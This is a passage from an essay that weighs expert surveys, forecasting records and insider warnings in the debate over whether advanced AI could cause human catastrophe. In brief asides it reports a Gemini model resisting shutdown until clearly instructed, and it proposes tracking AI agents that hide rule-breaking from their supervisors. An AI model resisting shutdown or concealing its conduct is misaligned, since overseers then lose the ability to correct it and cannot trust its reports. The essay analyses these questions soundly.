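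Yudkowsky and Soares can believe AI researchers who say they don't understand their models, and still doubt the researchers' plans for controlling them, without being inconsistent. If engineers at a chemical plant told the neighbours that a tank could explode but that the sprinklers would put the fire out, the neighbours might reasonably believe the warning and doubt the assurance. The engineers know their tank and gain nothing by admitting that it is dangerous, whereas the assurance is convenient for them and perhaps untested. The comparison works less well for executives, who may attract investors by saying how powerful their product is.

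Yudkowsky and Soares can't use Hinton's opinion to support a much stronger claim than he makes. If he thinks a risk of somewhat more than 10 percent is "not unreasonable", that should worry a reader who had put it at 1 percent. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that his opinion should make a reader who had put it at 95 percent less certain.

Critics are also choosing their experts selectively if they quote LeCun as a great scientist but dismiss Hinton as speaking outside his field, as the chemist Linus Pauling did when he promoted vitamin C. A fair test for either side is whether it still trusts an expert who says something unwelcome. Nanda said that Andreessen Horowitz was wrong about the black box problem, which helped Yudkowsky and Soares's case. His team also found that Gemini stopped resisting shutdown once it had clear instructions, and readers who accepted his statement about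 the black box should take this finding just as seriously.

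## What surveys show about technical knowledge and concern

If people fear AI because they don't understand it, people who know more about how it works should worry less. Brooks implied this when he said that the people who give warnings don't work in AI. A survey could test the idea by measuring both what people know and how worried they are. Most surveys have instead used a job or a publication as a stand-in for knowledge, and one well-known poll didn't ask about worry.

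Before there was much data, people argued with lists of names. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered one such list with a counter-list of professors and industry scientists who had spoken strongly about superintelligence or its dangers. Both lists could be accurate, because a list can show that some experts hold a view without showing how common that view is.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

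AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a one-question survey that the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, emailed to 193 of its Fellows in March 2016 on behalf of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. Etzioni quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 Fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never.

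Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him group the 54 Fellows who expected superintelligence after that with the 20 who never expected it.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that he had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell was one of the Fellows who had replied. He had chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had used that answer as evidence that he wasn't worried. Dafoe and Russell asked whether we should also ignore climate change if its worst effects are decades away. They added that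 Etzioni could just as easily have written the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

"Inevitable" is too strong, since a person can expect something to happen without thinking it can't be prevented. But their main objection is correct, since a 35-year-old who expects to retire in 30 years still has a reason to save.

They also noted that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. People remember this story because Rutherford was wrong, and they rarely retell cases in which an eminent scientist dismissed an idea and nothing came of it.

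Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked the right people the right question. Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Dafoe and Russell's argument is weaker than it sounds because only 29 researchers replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. An outcome can also be bad on balance without being a catastrophe.

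Etzioni responded on November 2. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said scientists should judge claims about the risk by data, and that his article had provided some. He wrote of the remaining disagreements that "time will tell". He did not explain how a question about dates could show what people thought about danger.

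### Bostrom's four groups of experts

The survey that Dafoe and Russell cited covered three other groups as well. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that they invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These are the average probabilities for the two extremes:

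| Group | Replies | Extremely good | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 28% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 31% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 8% |

The most worried group, from the conferences on general intelligence, consisted mostly of people who build AI systems, and they were more worried than the philosophers. Müller and Bostrom say that the vast majority of people at those conferences do technical work, but still label this group and the philosophers "theoretical" and the last two groups "technical". Under those labels, the technical people look far less worried, as Brooks would predict.

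This group stood out for how powerful they expected AI to become. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching human level was 90 percent, compared with 50 percent among the most cited authors. People who expect more from AI have more reason both to hope and to fear, and the conference-goers gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 52 percent, compared with 28 percent among the most cited authors. The conference-goers had also chosen to attend a conference for people who think general AI is worth pursuing.

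People who found the subject silly may not have replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part because he thought that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Here a philosopher was applying the knowledge requirement to AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether Dreyfus was typical.

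Experts disagreed about the risk from advanced AI long before anyone built an LLM. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie described in 1973. It included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

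### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of these surveys. For the first, in 2016, it wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied. It showed them a short argument by Russell that advanced AI might pursue goals badly out of line with ours. Seventy percent said this problem was at least moderately important, but 63 percent said working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Slate Star Codex, whose author disclosed that the survey's leader was his girlfriend, pointed out how odd this combination was. Many researchers evidently accepted the argument but didn't think the problem was urgent.

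In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a much larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading venues, and 2,778 people responded. Asked about AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. Thirty-eight percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. The median was also 5 percent in 2016 and 2022.

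These researchers know much more about AI than most people do, and most of them didn't dismiss the danger. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked to what extent concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 44 percent said "to a large extent" and 11 percent said "almost entirely". The question didn't specify which risks or whose concerns. A researcher might have been thinking of a neighbour who believes that chatbots are already conscious, and could without contradiction put the risk of extinction at 5 percent.

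Within the sample, we can look for signs that more expertise goes with less worry:

- Researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median, 5 percent.
- Of those whose work other researchers had cited more than 10,000 times, 56 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents.
- Of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field, 48 percent did so.

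Only the last figure gives Brooks much support, and it is hard to interpret. Someone with 20 years' experience in 2023 had seen a lot of hype come to nothing, but had also trained in the field long before the transformer existed.

People who had thought more about the subject were slightly more worried. When asked about the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, those who had thought about it a lot had a median estimate of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues note that worry may be what makes people think about the subject. In one table in their appendix, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. In the next table, the median for people who had thought more is only 5 percent. The two tables can't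 both be right if they describe the same people, so neither is a safe basis for an argument.

Critics of the survey often mention its 15 percent response rate. In principle this matters a great deal. On one version of the extinction question, 47 percent of respondents gave a figure of 10 percent or more. If none of the people who ignored the invitation would have done so, the true share among everybody invited would be

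0.15 × 47% ≈ 7%

and if all of them would have, it would be 7% + 85%, or 92 percent. The survey's answer therefore depends on the people who replied being reasonably typical.

In *FAQ*, a defence of the method, Grace gives some reasons to think the respondents were representative of the researchers invited. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Most convincingly, people who said they had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 percent, so activists who rushed to take the survey can't have produced that figure. Unworried researchers may still have been more likely to delete the email because the future of AI doesn't interest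 them.

The exact number is less reliable than the general finding. Grace and colleagues asked one random group for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and another for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second possibility is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, but its median estimate was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question.

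Most of these authors were not specialists in language models either. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of a group closer to that specialty, researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Of the 327 who took part, 36 percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A large minority of these specialists took the danger seriously, but we can't tell whether the group was more or less worried than other AI researchers, who answered different questions. The specialists also answered before most of them had seen ChatGPT.

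### Field's test of familiarity

Severin Field came closest to measuring knowledge directly. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

Four terms came from machine learning, the broader field that includes LLMs. The two easy ones were "machine learning algorithms" and "logistic regression". The two harder ones were "empirical risk minimization" (choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data) and "Markov random fields" (statistical models of how neighbouring things, such as the pixels in a picture, depend on one another). The other four terms came from AI safety: the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (ways to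 supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that AI should do what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed).

The participants then said how far they agreed with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

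The camps overlap more than these names suggest. Seventy-seven percent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned, and 43 percent agreed that the risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements, since the figures add up to 120 percent. Holding both views is reasonable, just as someone can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of plane crashes and still want engineers to worry about them.

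People who knew AI safety terms better tended to be more concerned about AI, contrary to the common view that worry comes from ignorance. The better people knew the term "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to agree that the risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15 percent thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

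Field reports that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms, though he gives no correlation. He suggests that these people know less about current systems because they are concerned about future ones. Taken at face value, his survey partly supports both sides, since worried people knew more about the arguments for worrying but a little less about machine learning.

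But the evidence is weak. Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers (the square of the −0.23 correlation). With 111 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

The safety researchers may account for much of it. They made up 9 percent of the sample, and all nine of their average scores are whole numbers of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered the questions about beliefs. Most came from a fellowship in AI safety that also funded the survey. On a five-point scale, they scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on whether the risks are overstated. Suppose they also scored 2 points higher on knowing instrumental convergence, and that among the other participants the two things had no connection at all. The correlation for the whole sample would then be

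r = p(1 − p) × (difference in familiarity) × (difference in belief) / (s₁ × s₂)

where p is the safety researchers' share of the answers, about 0.08, and s₁ and s₂ measure how widely each set of scores is spread. Field gives a spread of 1.19 for the belief. If we guess 1.4 for familiarity, the result is about −0.15. So seven people could produce roughly two thirds of the correlation.

People who respond to a survey about AI safety may be unusually interested in it, as Field acknowledges. The correlation between knowing the research and being concerned also doesn't show which causes the other. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but worry could equally lead people to read it.

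In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned participants to read a short passage, such as an extract from Russell about the risks or, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Their views hardly changed. If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading one should have had some effect. But a few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people got past this stage.

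Familiarity with the terms is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because people can understand an idea without knowing its name. Most participants barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the phrase means. And 43 percent of these experts said they had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, although pretraining an LLM is an example of it. None of the eight terms is specific to LLMs, so a participant could know a great deal about Markov random fields and not know what attention does, or the reverse.

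In the survey's abstract, Field writes that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew it fairly well or better. Sixty-three percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the other 37 percent, at least, had heard of it.

### Voters, students and a Harvard audience

Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of about 2,000 US voters, in which the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned than those who hadn't. That fits the idea that familiarity reduces concern. But in a separate survey, AI researchers, who have far more experience with AI, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. The comparison is rough because the two surveys, which covered harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, worded their questions differently. Still, the results are hard to reconcile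 with the view that concern steadily declines as knowledge grows.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that in 2023, 70 percent of US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI Impacts didn't put that statement to AI researchers, so we don't know how many of them would agree.

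The physicist Greg Kestin and Soares also surveyed the audience when Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin interviewed him on stage and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys.

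Before the event, the typical estimate was between 40 and 60 percent, and people who had read a lot about the subject answered much like people who had read little. After about an hour, 9 of the 15 who had known only a little had raised their estimates and none had lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none had raised their estimates and 2 had lowered them.

The survey does not establish that knowledge protects people from a persuasive speaker. Kestin and Soares wonder whether the experts got more out of one of Kestin's questions, about whether LLMs might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, but two people are too few to support an explanation. People who already know the arguments also have less to learn from hearing them again, whether or not they agree with them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and the speaker co-wrote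 the study. The survey also asked how much people had heard about the arguments for existential risk, so an "expert" could know all of those arguments without knowing anything about transformers.

A larger study from the same year also doesn't show whether the experts with the most technical knowledge were the most worried or the least. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10 percent chance of turning catastrophic by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. A financial loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane has done that much damage, so these estimates are less alarming than they sound next to AI Impacts' 5 percent.

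### What nobody has measured

None of these surveys tested whether respondents knew how an LLM works. Researchers instead counted citations and years of work, or asked people to rate their own knowledge, which people often misjudge.

A better survey would ask factual questions, such as whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot changes its weights, what reinforcement learning adjusts, and whether engineers can read a model's reasons for an answer from its weights. It would also test what people know about the models' recent behaviour and, separately, whether they can state the main arguments for and against catastrophe. Researchers could then check whether, among people who know the arguments equally well, those who know more about the models still worry less. Field's results hint that knowledge of the models and knowledge of the arguments may have opposite effects on worry. If so, a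 survey that combines them could find no effect because the two offset each other.

An experiment would be better still. Kestin and Soares gave people an hour on the case for catastrophe, and Field gave them a few pages, but neither taught people how the models work. A university could run such an experiment by having half the students who sign up for a course on LLMs take it a term later, and asking all of them about the risks before and after the first group's term. If Edesess is right that knowing about the training makes alarming output look harmless, the students who had taken the course should be less worried than those still waiting to take it.

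Such a study would need more participants than Field had. A survey needs about 780 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.1. AI Impacts already surveys several times that many and would only have to add the questions.

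## Earlier predictions as a test of whom to believe

Another way to choose between people who disagree about AI is to compare their past predictions instead of their knowledge of its internals. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise available to a layperson. Both sides cite them, mostly against each other. Yudkowsky's critics cite his predictions about nanotechnology, Hinton's cite his prediction about radiologists, and LeCun's cite his remark about pushing a table.

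Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score:

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Somebody who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

### Yudkowsky and nanotechnology

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected that people would soon be able to build machines atom by atom and would use them to wipe out humanity. Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, collected this and other old claims in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which quotes Yudkowsky guessing that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". According to Yudkowsky, Eric Drexler, who had made the idea famous, was saying about 2013.

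Other documents from the time are consistent with the quotation. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of "making it" and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, in a mailing-list message that den Otter (1999) answered in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he put a 95 percent chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020 if progress continued at its current rate. It didn't arrive, so that forecast scores at least 0.95², or about 0.90. Yudkowsky has since said in his defense that almost nobody attached probability distributions to forecasts in 1999, but he did so in *The Plan*.

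His remedy was to build a superintelligence before anybody could build the weapons, and it is more awkward for him than the date because he now wants governments to ban superintelligence. He wanted to build it by 2010 at the latest and preferably by 2005, so anyone who trusted him then would have hurried to build it too.

Garfinkel's second example is from 2001, when Yudkowsky expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The third comes from his debates with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with a deep insight and little computing power, whose AI would rewrite itself and quickly become far more capable. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, and AI developers have since needed enormous amounts of both. (Garfinkel dates the exchange to 2008, but the page number he gives is for a live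 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky held in 2011, so Yudkowsky still held this view a year before neural networks came to dominate the field.) Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing it down by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

Garfinkel's remaining examples are less useful for judging Yudkowsky's track record. Two concern arguments that Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky trusted too much, and AI safety researchers still disagree about both. The last is Garfinkel's criticism that Yudkowsky hasn't publicly taken his failed predictions into account.

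Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He objected only to people giving Yudkowsky's near certainty more weight than the estimates of others who had thought hard about the subject. He also acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller list would make Yudkowsky's record look better.

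Yudkowsky's defenders replied that it was unfair to hold a man in his forties to what he wrote at 20. Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". A forecast he has disavowed is still part of his record, though it would matter if he had also changed the habit that produced it. Garfinkel suspects Yudkowsky hasn't, because he made the same kind of forecast about nanotechnology as about AI, that a new technology would very probably kill everyone, and soon.

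The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a better objection in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. People who have never made a bold claim have no embarrassing record, he argued, and for those who open up a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for it instead of ignoring him. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of something and everybody else thinks it 10 percent likely. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure, give the result 30 percent of the weight, and leave the rest to the others:

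0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that the exact level of confidence can matter enormously to people who have to make decisions. Preventing a pandemic does no lasting good if AI kills everyone. Someone who puts the chance of that at 50 percent should halve the value of pandemic prevention, and someone who puts it at 99.99 percent should divide the value by 10,000.

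I think both men are right, but about different uses of a track record. Yudkowsky took the dangers of advanced AI seriously long before most computer scientists did, which is a reason to read his arguments but not to adopt his probabilities.

Yudkowsky has also made the better forecast in at least one clear case. In 2021 and 2022, he and Paul Christiano compared forecasts on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at more than 16 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour him by about two to one, at least on the speed of AI progress. The result doesn't show which of them is right about catastrophe.

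### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) quotes him calling it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. That version is slightly unfair to Hinton, who allowed for a delay; Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives the deadline as five years, "or 10 at most".

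The ten years end in 2026, and radiologists are doing very well. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the average radiologist's salary that year at $571,000.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from his advice about whom to train. The jobs figures show that the advice was bad. They don't directly test the prediction, since a hospital could own software that reads scans better than its doctors and still need them to examine patients, advise surgeons and take responsibility for the diagnosis. American regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but only a few can work without a physician reading the image.

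AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That account is generous to him, because he had called the missed deadline obvious, and a forecast can't be proved wrong if the forecaster can always move the date.

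Few people knew more about neural networks than Hinton did in 2016. Gans remembers that Bengio and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, were on stage with him and that neither objected. But they may not have known what radiologists do all day. Marcus similarly complains that AI insiders know too little about the areas in which they predict disaster. Hinton had also worked in AI for about forty years, which is a problem for Brooks, who thought that people who work in AI know how hard it is to turn a result into a product.

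Hinton's critics less often mention his best prediction, which was that neural networks would work. For decades most AI researchers thought they were a dead end, but Hinton kept working on them. In 2012 he and two students entered one in a contest to recognise objects in photographs and won by a wide margin, and nearly the whole field then took up neural networks. He was right about their potential, though wrong about a narrower question of timing. His record is a good reason to listen when he says what neural networks will eventually be able to do, and to be wary when he attaches a date.

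### What LeCun said language models would never learn

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He reasoned that everyone knows this but no text in the world explains it. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later, and it easily answered questions about situations like this.

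LeCun has a partial defense. People had discussed his example online by then, so the answer might have been in GPT-4's training data, which included pictures as well as text. But chatbots also answered correctly when people changed the table to a tray and the object to a teapot. The simplest explanation is that ordinary writing contains a lot of indirect information about how objects behave. Novels, for example, often describe people bumping into tables and spilling things.

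In 2023 he made a more technical argument, about the way LLMs produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and an answer that has gone off course never recovers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed" and that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign.

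The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are permanent was wrong. Reasoning models detect some of their mistakes and backtrack. Agents can also test their work with other software, as Claude could while working on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These models still produce one token at a time, the feature LeCun blamed, though he might say that long reasoning and outside checking amount to the redesign he asked for.

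This failed prediction is especially relevant to the knowledge requirement because LeCun argued the way the requirement's supporters would like everyone to argue. He started with a true fact about how LLMs generate text, rather than with science fiction or a general theory of intelligence, and drew a conclusion about what they could never do. The conclusion was wrong even though he understood the design as well as anybody.

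LeCun has had successes too, including a remarkable one in 2016, when he compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was learning to predict from unlabelled data, the icing was learning from labelled examples, and the cherry was reinforcement learning. Although LeCun went on to underestimate what this approach would produce, OpenAI used roughly the same one to make ChatGPT six years later, with a vast amount of pretraining, some fine-tuning on good answers, and comparatively little reinforcement learning.

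Hinton expected too much of AI in 2016, and LeCun expected too little in 2022. They shared a prize for the same research, so a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to explain why they erred in opposite directions.

### A tournament for forecasters

Anecdotes about three famous men can't show whether technical knowledge improves forecasts in general. A better test would be to ask many people the same questions at the same time, then see whose answers turn out to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes an attempt at this that ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

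Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later in mixed teams where the two groups tried to persuade each other. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive explanations. For questions that could not be scored for decades, they asked participants to predict the other participants' answers, which could be scored sooner.

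The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI specialists' median was 3 percent. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Depending on whom they trust, readers can conclude that the superforecasters hadn't studied the subject enough or that people who choose to work on a danger tend to believe in it. About two in five of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

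By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports these results for the four on AI progress, three of them scores on standard tests of language models:

| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
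| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. On average, the specialists gave these outcomes a 24.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. This favours the specialists, but by less than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios between the two columns, because the four results aren't independent. Three involve mathematics or exam questions, and someone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them for the same reason. It is safer to treat the four as little more than one surprise, which favours the specialists by perhaps three to one.

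Even that may overstate how much their knowledge helped. The experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists in any technology expect it to advance quickly, and the AI experts were more accurate because AI happened to do so.

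Across all the resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a group of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains this by noting that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy much more than picking the right kind of forecaster.

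The tournament therefore gives modest support to the idea that AI specialists see AI progress coming sooner than other people do. It doesn't show that knowing about the models' internals helped, because the experts also knew much else about AI, such as which problems other laboratories were working on and how fast scores had been rising.

The organisers had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust. They compared participants' accuracy scores with their estimates of existential risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

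### Why extinction forecasts are so hard to score

Somebody can forecast a test score by extending a line on a graph, but to forecast a catastrophe they also have to judge what goals training produces and whether companies will correct the bad ones. Yudkowsky and Christiano made different forecasts about the Olympiad, yet both think an AI takeover is a serious possibility. Somebody else could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still expect the models to be harmless.

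Another weakness of the famous misses is that opponents chose them. Someone who gets 80 of 100 bold predictions right still has 20 misses, and Garfinkel used only six examples. To judge a record, we need to know how many predictions the person made and whether other people found them surprising at the time. Almost nobody has checked this for Yudkowsky, Hinton or LeCun, partly because so many of their predictions are too vague to mark right or wrong.

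Waiting to see whether we survive won't help much either. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. If humanity survives the ten years, both will have expected that outcome, the first with 90 percent confidence and the second with 99.9 percent. A reader who began by trusting them equally should then favour the second by only 53 to 47.

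Yudkowsky's conditional claim is in principle easier to refute. If someone built a superhuman AI under present conditions and people were still alive a few years later, he would have been badly wrong. But anyone deciding whether to allow such an AI needs an answer before it is built.

That leaves predictions about events on the way to a catastrophe. They are useful only if the two sides expect different things. Suppose people who are worried give some event an 80 percent chance, and people who aren't worried give it 20 percent. Whether or not the event happens, the odds between their views shift by a factor of four. If both sides give it 90 percent, we learn nothing about which side is right, however dramatic the event is. Nearly everyone now expects another mathematical breakthrough, so we would learn little about danger from the next one.

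A good question would be about a disputed step in the argument, such as whether training gives models goals their makers didn't intend. For example, will the best AI agents of 2028 hide rule-breaking from their supervisors more often, per million ordinary tasks, than those of 2026? People who think more capable models will be harder to correct should say yes, while Barnett and colleagues, who expect developers to find and fix such problems, should say no. Having both sides commit to an answer in advance would also address the complaint that no observation could count against the case for catastrophe.

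The wording needs care. The question should cover ordinary use, because sceptics can dismiss a test that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. It also needs a referee. The 2022 tournament found a neat solution to the problem of defining artificial general intelligence by asking whether Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that it exists. (Superforecasters gave that 1 percent and the experts 9 percent.)

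In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who make new forecasts roughly every month. If the panel were regularly asked how models will behave, it could build up in a few years the sort of forecasting record that Yudkowsky, Hinton and LeCun don't have. But someone would have to count cases of hidden rule-breaking by models, and the logs of what agents do belong mostly to the companies that sell the agents.

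## Warnings from inside AI companies and the charge of self-interest

AI companies hold the logs of what their agents do, so their employees are in the best position to know what goes on. Some have quit and publicly expressed concern. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) lists twelve such departures, starting with the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, later compared the company's work to the Titanic in testimony to the US Senate, saying the ship needed lifeboats even if the people in charge were convinced it was safe. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the staff constantly faced pressure to set aside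 what mattered most, but he gave no concrete examples.

Jacob Coxon's departure, the twelfth, got far more attention than the others. Brooks had answered Hawking by saying that Hawking didn't work in AI, but that objection didn't apply to Coxon.

### From Coxon's resignation to Trump's "hoax"

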